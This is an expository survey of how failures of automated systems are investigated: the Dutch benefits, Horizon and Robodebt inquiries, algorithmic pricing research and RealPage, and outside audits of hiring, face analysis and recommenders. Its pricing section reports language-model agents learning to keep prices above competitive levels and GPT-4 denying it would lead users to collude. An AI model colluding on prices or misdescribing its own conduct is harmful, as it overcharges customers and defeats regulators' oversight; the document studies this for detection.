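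Officials at the social affairs ministry had warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who had believed advertisements for "free childcare". Victims began writing to the minister that December. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, published a report on 232 families in one fraud investigation. The state secretary responsible thought it was an isolated case. He realised only in June 2019 that officials had wrongly treated those parents as potential fraudsters, and he learned of similar cases that summer. In October 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, abandoned its support for "all or nothing". The cabinet introduced proportionate repayment that December, more than six years after the officials' first warning.

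### Horizon

Most British post offices belong to subpostmasters, self-employed people who run a branch under contract. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, a Fujitsu system that recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to make up the difference.

A software error could make Horizon's calculated figure too high even when no money was missing. In 2015 a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not respond properly, and when she pressed the key again, Horizon recorded the delivery again. It counted the £8,000 four times in total, so the branch seemed to be £24,000 short.

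Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at around 1,000. Many more people paid for shortfalls without going to court. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, concluded in the first volume of its report that there was a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. At least 59 had considered suicide.

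Subpostmasters complained of unexplained shortfalls from Horizon's early years, and the magazine Computer Weekly published seven of their stories in 2009. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its main technical witness had known of faults but had not told courts about them. The Post Office had largely stopped prosecuting subpostmasters over shortfalls by 2015 but went on defending Horizon. A civil case brought by 555 subpostmasters ended that defence. The High Court ruled in the case in December 2019 that earlier versions of the system had not been reliable. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024. Branches were still using a later version of Horizon in 2025.

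### Why the safeguards failed

Robodebt shifted the burden of proof from DHS staff to recipients, who had to show that they did not owe a debt. The debts covered fortnights up to five years in the past, although DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and others were on bad terms with the recipients who needed their help. In the Netherlands, case workers thought parents had probably not acted in good faith, and subpostmasters in Britain had to explain losses that only Fujitsu's records could explain.

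This arrangement was unfair, and it also hid errors from DHS. Because DHS treated silence as grounds for a debt, its figures did not distinguish people who had moved house from people who had been overpaid. A less accurate method would have produced more debts and, on paper, more savings.

The law of evidence also put subpostmasters at a disadvantage. English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the prosecution to prove that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that section on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought the requirement burdensome and often pointless. The Law Commission had a fair case for breathalysers and shop tills. But a subpostmaster could rebut the presumption only by pointing to a fault, and the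 people who knew about the faults worked for Fujitsu and the Post Office.

General reliability is also weak evidence about what caused a particular shortfall. If Horizon handled five million transactions a day and got one in a million wrong, it would be very reliable but would still make about 1,800 errors a year. The Post Office prosecuted where there were shortfalls rather than at random, which is where one would expect to find the errors that look like theft. A court would have needed to know how often shortfalls came from faults and how often from theft, but the presumption allowed it to convict without this information.

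Appeals should have been the best source of warning about Australia's Robodebts. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside some of the debts because averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS followed the tribunal's order in each case but otherwise ignored its reasoning. The tribunal's first-level decisions were not public, but they would have become public if DHS had appealed to the second level. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's finding that this lack of publication "shielded" DSS from bad publicity. The DHS official in charge of internal reviews testified that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

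People who appeal are more confident than most and probably have stronger cases, so their success rate is a poor estimate of the error rate among everyone else. That matters less when they win on a point of law, because the same reasoning applies to everyone whose debt was calculated the same way. DHS could have learned from a single well-reasoned decision that averaging cannot prove anyone's debt.

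Dutch appeals failed in a different way. The tax administration handled objections slowly, and its reviewers were not independent of the original decision-makers. In 2009 the government's own lawyers thought the law left room for proportionate repayment and called the strict approach only "arguable", but the administration chose it and defended it in court. Once the Council of State had accepted the strict approach, officials told ministers that there was no legal alternative, and each judgment made the next appeal harder to win.

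DSS took legal advice on Robodebt several times but used it selectively. In early 2017 one of its lawyers wrote that DHS could rely on averaging "as a last resort", without citing any statute or case. Officials gave this advice to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, but withheld the 2014 advice until he pressed for it. They then explained the contradiction between the two by claiming that DHS had since changed the process to let recipients correct the figures. Holmes found that this was untrue because the plan had included that step from the start. In August 2018 outside solicitors drafted an opinion that averaging was not permissible. DSS never had the draft finalised and never acted on it.

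The Ombudsman's investigation arguably left recipients worse off than if there had been none. His April 2017 report said the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited it in response to critics for the next two years. But he had relied on the departments to understand the scheme, and DHS staff had contributed a good deal to the report. A reviewer who depends on the operator's account can make that account seem more credible.

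### Establishing responsibility

The software showed none of this. Holmes could reconstruct it because she had the 2014 advice, the cabinet proposal and the emails sent in between, and could ask the people who wrote them what they had meant. This evidence let her rule out the innocent explanation that the plan had changed between the legal advice and the cabinet decision, because the number of cases and the expected savings had hardly changed.

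Deciding who had acted dishonestly was harder. Holmes referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter, which became public nearly two and a half years later, as Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports. After hearing from more than 40 witnesses in interviews and private hearings, the commission found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of DHS had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four of corruption, including Scott Morrison, who had approved work on the plan as minister and later became prime minister.

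The anti-corruption body did not refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to it were inadmissible in a criminal court. Compelling people to talk helps bring out the facts, but it can also make a sanction harder to impose. Kun's view that there is no accountability without a sanction therefore seems demanding.

An inquiry can also answer only the questions in its remit. The Dutch parliament told its committee to concentrate on ministers and the most senior officials and left the use of nationality to the data protection authority, so no single body examined how the model and the repayment rules worked together. Poor record-keeping made the committee's task harder. A second parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), looked at fraud policy more widely. Britain's Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry is examining what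 senior executives at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew and when, but its first volume covers only harm and compensation, according to its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). The inquiry's website showed no later volume in July 2026. Police are waiting for the full report before they recommend charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

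A larger gap is that governments set up inquiries after disasters, so the findings cannot show how often similar systems work well. DHS had matched tax data against benefit records for years before Robodebt without a comparable scandal. This suggests that the matching itself was not the problem, but it is only one agency's history. Estimating how often such systems go wrong takes other methods, such as the outcome tests that researchers have run on fraud models from Rotterdam and Amsterdam. Experiments on human reviewers are also needed, because inquiries leave open how well staff would have caught the errors if DHS had kept people in the process.

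### Redress and legal change

Compensation has been slow everywhere. When the second Dutch inquiry reported in February 2024, its first witnesses, Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, were still fighting to get their children back from foster care (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024).

British ministers had promised subpostmasters "full and fair" redress without defining it. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) sets out Williams's recommendation that they explain it as the amount a civil court would award. By 30 September 2026 more than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The department opened independent reviews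 for people who think they settled for too little, and ordered an investigation into software that branches used before Horizon. Lloyd notes that one such program, Capture, was probably faulty too.

Other convictions are still under review. DWP, whose fraud model flags requests for benefit advances, prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that DWP was taking a long time to re-examine these cases. The legal presumption that computers work correctly also remained in place after the scandal. The Ministry of Justice did not ask for evidence on whether to change it until January 2025, more than five years after the High Court's ruling.

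The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. It also recommended making first-level tribunal decisions on important points of law public and giving officials a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. In its *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, but some only in principle, which may not commit it to much. In September 2025 it agreed to pay Robodebt's victims a further A$475 million, on top of the refunds and an earlier settlement.

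Terry Carney is a former tribunal member whose published criticism of averaging helped prompt the solicitors' opinion of 2018. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), he imagines a flawed automated scheme introduced after Robodebt and first asks how citizens would discover that automation might be behind a mistake. Changes to Australia's Privacy Act that take effect on 10 December 2026 partly address this by requiring organisations to state in their privacy policies when they use personal data in automated decisions with significant effects. In Britain, DWP's privacy policy already mentions artificial intelligence, but claimants still cannot tell whether the model flagged their request.

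## Simulations and market data on pricing software

A public inquiry can find out who knew about a fault and kept quiet, but pricing software may overcharge customers without anyone having planned it. Competition law mostly targets agreements. Two petrol station owners who arrange by phone to raise their prices are breaking the law, but the law is much more lenient if each watches the other's prices and chooses not to undercut them. Economists call this tacit collusion. Regulators have tolerated it partly because they think people can rarely keep it up without talking to each other. If programs are better at it, prices could rise with no conversation between sellers for regulators to discover.

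### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products and each leaves its price to a Q-learning program. Q-learning is a simple kind of trial-and-error learning. The program keeps a table that estimates how much profit each possible price will eventually bring in each situation. Here the situation is the pair of prices the two firms charged last time. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries in the table. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

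new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here, s is the situation, a is the price the program chose, π is the profit it earned and s′ is the situation that followed. The last term is the highest entry for that new situation. The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ, usually 0.95, sets how much a future profit counts compared with the same profit now. The program starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to those with the highest entries. It has no information about demand and no instruction to cooperate.

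Calvano and colleagues compared the resulting profits with two benchmarks. The competitive profit is what a firm earns when each firm sets the price that maximises its own profit in a single period, given the other's price. The monopoly profit is what a firm would earn if one owner set both prices to maximise the firms' combined profit.

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

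A gain of 0% means full competition and 100% means a perfect cartel. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning settings. In the combination the researchers studied most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

High profits alone do not prove collusion, because badly trained programs might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. To check this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In this market each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. In runs where both programs had settled on 1.78, the second program responded to a cut of any size by lowering its price to about 1.54. The first program also kept its price low, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first program's discounted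 profits by 3–4% on average. Across all the runs, cutting the price was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

After a small price cut, both programs lowered their prices below the reduced price, which is hard to explain if prices were drifting back to normal. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, so neither could respond to a cut, profits fell close to the competitive level. These results are good evidence that the prospect of a price war was keeping prices up, even though each program had only a table in which price cuts led to less profitable situations.

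### Learning time and realism

The programs learn very slowly. With middling settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to stabilize, or about eight years if they change prices every five minutes. Prices start to rise well before that, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though this could still take months at one price change every five minutes.

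The simulated market is also simpler than most real ones. When one firm entered and left at random, the gain dropped below 60% and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. The researchers did not test lasting changes in a single firm's costs. Such changes would make it harder to tell whether a rival had cut its price to steal customers or because its costs had fallen. Both firms also used the same kind of program, which may make coordination easier.

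Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, avoided the long training period by using language models, which are already trained, to set prices. They used nearly the same market and told GPT-4, in plain English, to maximise long-run profit. In each period the model received up to 100 periods of price history and its own notes from the previous period. The researchers did not tell it that its rival was a program, and the two could communicate only through their prices.

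Prices were above the competitive level within 300 periods. Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit came first, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The other mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales, which led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. In February 2026 they repeated the profit-first version with GPT-5.2, a model released two months earlier. Profits averaged 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. On Calvano and colleagues' measure, that is about 43% of the way from competitive to monopoly profits.

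The researchers also restarted the GPT-4 runs from earlier points, replacing a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. Each replacement also erased the model's other notes, but that alone would be unlikely to move prices in opposite directions.

There is less evidence that these models punished price cuts. When a rival's price was a dollar lower, a model's next price was on average only about 10 cents lower under the profit-first instructions and about 2 cents lower under the other instructions. When a model with one set of instructions faced a model with the other, the one that charged less earned more. Fish and colleagues count any price above the competitive level as collusion if learning programs produce it without being designed to. Calvano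 and colleagues also require a threat that makes undercutting unprofitable. By that stricter test, the language models may only have been reluctant to compete. Customers pay just as much either way, but a more aggressive competitor should find it easier to bring down high prices that rest on reluctance.

Language models can also limit competition by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models chose how much of several products to sell and ended up specialising in different ones.

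### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used frequent price records from every station in the country to study what happened next. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in a station's pricing that suggest a program is setting the prices, such as a change in how often the price moves. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available.

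Stations choose whether to adopt the software, and one that expects higher margins for some other reason may be more likely to do so. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, because a head office that equips hundreds of stations is probably not responding to local conditions at any one of them.

In the study's working paper, Assad and co-authors reported that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with competition. If the software simply judged demand better than a manager could, it should also have raised margins at stations with no competitors nearby. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. For a station making 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase is a little over 2 cents.

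This pattern is what one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other, and it is harder to explain by better forecasting. But that interpretation depends on having identified the adopters correctly. A new manager or a change in a brand's pricing policy could cause the same kind of break. Random mistakes of this kind would probably make the effect look smaller than it was. It would be a more serious problem if two neighbouring stations had begun reacting closely to each other for some other reason, because both might then look like adopters even though software had not caused their higher margins.

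The price data also cannot show what the software was doing. A simple rule that instantly matched every price cut by the competitor across the road would also make cutting prices pointless, without any learning. Nobody outside the firms could check whether the software used such a rule without seeing the programs.

### RealPage

The best-known American case about pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose programs recommend rents to landlords. The federal government and several states sued it in August 2024. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage collected private information from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and used it to advise all of them. The government also alleged that the software would not recommend a rent below a floor calculated from competitors' data but could recommend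 one above the matching ceiling.

RealPage's lawyer said the company's use of anonymised data had led to lower rents and fewer empty flats, The Independent reported in *DOJ touts victory for renters as deal is reached over ‘secret algorithm’*. No court has decided who is right. Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that the company and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025 that required no admission of wrongdoing, and that a federal judge approved it in May 2026.

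The settlement lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four. With narrow exceptions, the software may use only the landlord's own data and public information to recommend a rent. RealPage may still train its models on competitors' private data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. The software must be able to go below its floor as easily as above its ceiling, and landlords must be able to reject its recommendations. A monitor chosen by the government will check compliance for three years, and the government may inspect the code.

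A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said the settlement "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". That seems too strong, since the settlement stops landlords from tracking each other's current private rents through the software. But a model can still learn from old data how tenants respond to a rent increase, and competing landlords will still benefit from what it learns from their pooled records.

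The settlement did not include the ten states that had joined the federal suit, and North Carolina's own case was still active in May 2026, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. In October 2026 another federal court approved settlements worth $359.9 million between renters and 41 landlords and property managers, who deny wrongdoing. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that the money will be divided using estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. These estimates are not court findings, and the renters' claims against RealPage itself continue.

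The governors of California and New York signed laws against rent-setting software in October 2025, and cities including Philadelphia and Seattle have passed ordinances. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers pricing software that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. It is less clear what such a law could do about firms that each build their own program.

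### Testing programs together

The RealPage allegations describe competitors pooling private data through one company. An inspector can look for that, because the code and training records show whose data the software uses. In Calvano and colleagues' simulation, each program uses only its own profits and the prices both firms have charged, so an inspector would find no shared supplier or shared private data.

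As with the two bookshops' pricing rules, inspecting such programs one at a time can miss the problem. An auditor reading one program's table would see that it lowers its price when its rival does, but a competitive program might do the same. Testing the program against a standard opponent could also mislead, because trained programs coordinate poorly with new partners at first.

Reading a language model's instructions would not help much either, since the two sets Fish and colleagues used both look like ordinary business advice. Asking the model would also not help much. When they asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

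Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand firms' pricing programs and test them in a simulation of the industry, which they cannot do with human managers. Their rematching experiment implies that an authority would need several competitors' programs, with everything they had learned intact, and would have to run them against each other. It could then force one program to cut its price and see whether the others' responses made the cut unprofitable. If the programs used language models, the authority would need many runs, because the same model can set different prices in identical circumstances.

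An authority without access to the programs can still compare margins across markets, as Assad and colleagues did. It could be more confident in the comparison if firms had to report when they started using pricing software, because it would no longer have to guess which firms had adopted it.

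## Testing a system from outside with artificial and volunteer users

Outsiders who cannot inspect a company's programs can give them inputs and record the outputs. Testers have posed as job applicants, run artificial accounts on social media and asked volunteers to share what a platform showed them. They do not need the operator's cooperation, although operators can make testing difficult.

### Matched applications

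Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them applications that are identical except for one detail, such as a name that suggests the applicant's sex or ethnicity. The tester decides at random which version each employer receives. If one version gets clearly fewer replies, employers are reacting to that trait or to something else they infer from the detail, such as age or social class.

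Employers rarely reply, so testers need many applications. Suppose 10% of one group get a callback, and the tester wants to be able to detect a fall to 8% in the other. The number of applications needed in each group is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two callback rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the tester accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none. The value of z₂ is 0.84 if the tester wants an 80% chance, or 80% power, of detecting a real difference of this size. This gives

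n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,200

or about 6,400 applications in total. The formula squares the gap between the rates, so detecting a fall to 9% would take about 13,500 per group. A study with a few hundred applications that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that employers treat both groups equally.

Sending both versions of a CV to the same employer usually takes fewer applications than sending them to different employers, but a recruiter who notices two nearly identical CVs may guess that it is a test. A screening program is easier to test, because a tester with access can submit the same CV repeatedly and change only the name. But the tester learns nothing about other employers' programs from thousands of submissions to one program. And if the tester sees only callbacks, they cannot tell whether the software or a recruiter rejected the applicant.

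Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, ran a similar test on Google's advertising system in 2013, using 2,184 names associated with Black or white people. Ads that suggested an arrest record were far more likely to appear with Black-sounding names. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) suggests that Google may have targeted those names deliberately, or that people who searched for them may have clicked on such ads more often. Sweeney's test could not establish which explanation was right.

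### Gender Shades

Testers of face-analysis software usually compare photographs of different people, so they cannot match their cases as closely as two CVs can be matched. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliamentarians because they are public figures whose photographs are on government websites under permissive licences. The portraits also have similar poses and lighting. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point medical scale, which the researchers divided into a lighter and a darker half.

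About 80% of the people in one existing test set and 86% in another had lighter skin, so a program could do badly on darker-skinned women and still get a good overall score. In the new set, darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces. The programs' error rates reached 34.7% for these women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

The gap is so wide that, by the sample-size formula, about 16 faces per group would be enough to detect it, although the formula is unreliable for such small numbers. The study had about 270 darker-skinned women, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. Differences between the photographs are a more serious concern, because most of the darker-skinned people came from different countries than the lighter-skinned people, and their parliaments may have used different cameras. Comparing members within South Africa's parliament, where about a fifth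 had lighter skin, provides a partial check.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the software to find out whether the companies had responded to being named. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++, had released new versions within seven months. The new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group in August 2018.

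This suggests that publicity made a difference. But there were no earlier measurements for Amazon and Kairos, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew which portraits the researchers had used and could have focused on doing well on those.

These results are now old. IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft said in 2022 that it would withdraw gender classification. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) found that commercial programs still classified women less accurately than men. On photographs of cricketers from rich countries, the gap ranged from nearly 3% for Microsoft to nearly 10% for Face++. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that gaps between demographic groups also persist in software that recognises faces or estimates age and emotion. The companies seem to have reduced the fault that the audit measured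 but not removed related ones.

### Artificial accounts on YouTube

A recommender system keeps adjusting to what a user does, so a single pair of inputs is not enough to test it. Testers create artificial accounts, often called sock puppets, and run them with scripted programs. They can keep location, age and viewing the same across accounts and vary one thing at a time. They also run identical accounts side by side, because even those receive different recommendations. A difference in recommendations between scripts is meaningful only if it is larger than the variation between identical accounts.

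Artificial accounts are good at showing that a recommender can behave in a particular way. For example, *AutoLike* (2025) describes a study of YouTube in Ethiopia that combined interviews with artificial accounts. The study found that YouTube could recommend sexual videos even when people searched for ordinary television programmes.

A recommender's effect on ordinary viewers is harder to establish. Many people feared that YouTube was radicalising its users, and several audits found that accounts that blindly followed its recommendations received politically slanted ones. But the audits did not show what viewers would have watched if they had ignored the recommendations. They might have chosen videos that were equally slanted or more so.

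Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, dealt with this by giving artificial accounts the viewing histories of real people. They took 125 histories of 120 videos each from a large panel of American desktop users, and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right material. For each history, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One account then watched the person's actual next 60 videos. The other three stopped following the person and chose as follows:

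- the video at the top of the "up next" list;
- a random video from the top 30 in that list;
- a random video from the top 15 on the homepage.

The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and calculated

user preference = partisanship of the person's own viewing − partisanship of the rule-following account's viewing

A positive result means the person watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right material in the person's viewing history. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to a centrist's viewing habits. Far-right videos nearly vanished from the sidebar after the accounts had watched about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

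This is good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 did not lead passive viewers towards the far right. It does not cover the site before YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, and nobody can now recreate that earlier version. The accounts also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days.

The researchers' wider conclusion, that people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences, is less well supported. The histories came from people who had been using YouTube with its recommendations switched on, so earlier recommendations may have helped create some of what the formula counts as preference. People also choose from the videos they are shown. If a list contains one extreme video and 29 moderate ones, an account that picks at random will usually avoid the extreme one, but a viewer drawn to such videos will find it.

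### TikTok during the 2024 election

TikTok's main feed, "For You", gives users less choice than YouTube does, because the recommender selects almost everything in it. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the recommender treated accounts with Democratic and Republican interests alike. Each week for 27 weeks, they set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. The accounts were registered with ages between 22 and 24, according to PsyPost. On each account, the researchers played up to 400 videos aligned with one party, then spent six days playing whatever TikTok recommended.

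Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did. Much of it was hostile. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time. The researchers tested whether likes, shares and other measures of popularity could explain the imbalance, but it was larger than any of their 48 models predicted.

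The study's more than 280,000 recommendations came from only 323 accounts. Videos shown to the same account are not independent, so the results are less precise than they would be with that many independent observations. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that the team attempted 567 runs and lost the rest to dropped connections, bot detection and other problems. It also reports that the Republican training channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders, so TikTok may have been responding to that difference in style as well as to party.

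The imbalance could have come from the design of the recommender, the videos people were posting, or both, and the researchers do not claim that TikTok intended it. In January 2026 a joint venture led by American investors took over TikTok's US business and planned to retrain its recommender, so the results may not apply to the current feed.

### Public pages and volunteers' data

Researchers can learn what people are posting by collecting public pages automatically. A program can scrape the pages, loading them as a browser would, or request the data through an interface that the platform provides for other software. Researchers can keep the search terms, time and location constant and stay logged out to limit personalisation. However, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* that data collected through a platform's interface cannot show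 how the recommender behaves.

A collection of public pages is still useful as a baseline. If 60% of the political videos on a platform and 60% of those in a feed favour one party, the recommender is passing on an imbalance rather than adding to it.

Researchers need data from volunteers to find out what real people see. Some researchers ask people to request their own records from a platform and donate them. These records are realistic, but they do not show what would have happened if the person had behaved differently, and people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse.

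Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, avoided part of this problem by collecting two feeds for each person. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. The volunteers then rated the tweets in random order. Because both feeds belonged to the same person at the same moment, differences in who volunteers followed could not explain the results.

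Tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than those in the chronological feed, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger scores followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Readers also felt slightly worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked.

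The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets that volunteers said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but may have shown people more views they already agreed with.

These volunteers were paid online workers who used Chrome and said they followed at least 50 accounts, so the exact figures may not hold for other users. Twitter, now X, has also changed its ranking software since 2023. The study measured only reactions to individual tweets. To learn whether months of such tweets change anyone's politics, researchers have to run experiments that alter people's feeds.

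### Whether scripted accounts behave like people

The main objection to artificial accounts is that they don't behave like real users. A script may like every video with a certain hashtag and watch everything else to the end, while real TikTok users leave most videos unfinished. If the recommender responds to such details, the audit measures how it treats a very unusual user.

Mosnar and colleagues found some support for this objection. They repeated earlier TikTok audits in January and February 2025, using pairs of new accounts that differed in one kind of behaviour. An audit from about three and a half years earlier had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in the repeat, time spent watching a video had the strongest effect.

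TikTok's recommender may have changed, or it may never have received the signals whose effect the researchers were trying to measure. When the researchers asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts, the viewing histories were nearly complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website.

The difference between countries also depended on how the researchers compared the feeds' hashtags. Under a strict measure, feeds in different countries had far less in common than feeds within the United States. The gap was smaller under a looser measure, which counted two videos as alike if they shared any hashtag, with similarity of about 65% across countries and 80–90% within the United States.

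Researchers have since made their accounts more realistic. Ibrahim and colleagues used real phones, and *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) also moved its scripted accounts from TikTok's website to the app. Hosseinmardi and colleagues copied real people's viewing and pauses but halved the length of both.

Ibrahim and colleagues also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing content from their own side. This fits the audit but is only modest support for it, because people's feeds also reflect what they choose to watch, and they may not remember their feeds well.

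How realistic an artificial account needs to be depends on the claim being tested. If an account registered to a 13-year-old receives videos promoting self-harm after an hour of ordinary viewing, the platform has a fault even if no real child behaves exactly as the account did. Estimating how many children see such videos requires data from real users. Researchers can then use artificial accounts to test a suspected cause by repeating the same viewing with one thing changed.

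### Legal threats and loss of access

Testers who open fake accounts usually break the platform's terms of service. American researchers long feared that this could also be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers. Some sued the government because they wanted to create fictitious job seekers and vacancies to test hiring websites for discrimination. In March 2020 a federal judge ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a website's terms would not by itself violate the Act. Companies could still close researchers' accounts or sue the researchers for breach of contract.

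Projects with volunteers have also run into difficulties. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers used a browser extension to share the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said it had to protect privacy under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but a commission official replied that the settlement did not rule out such research. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, ended a volunteer study of Instagram that summer after what it described as a threat from Facebook.

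Privacy is a reasonable concern because a volunteer's feed contains other people's posts. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's personality quiz collected data about the friends of people who took it, and that data ended up with a political consultancy. Milli and colleagues limited this risk by collecting only public tweets.

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over reports that used posts the group had scraped. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that it was meant to punish the group for its criticism, and X appealed. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can discourage researchers who cannot afford a lawyer.

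Platforms have also restricted official access to their data. Milli and colleagues collected the chronological tweets for their study through Twitter's data interface, but the company ended free research access to it later in 2023. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement is open only to approved researchers. European law now gives some researchers a right to platform data, but it does not require platforms to allow artificial accounts.

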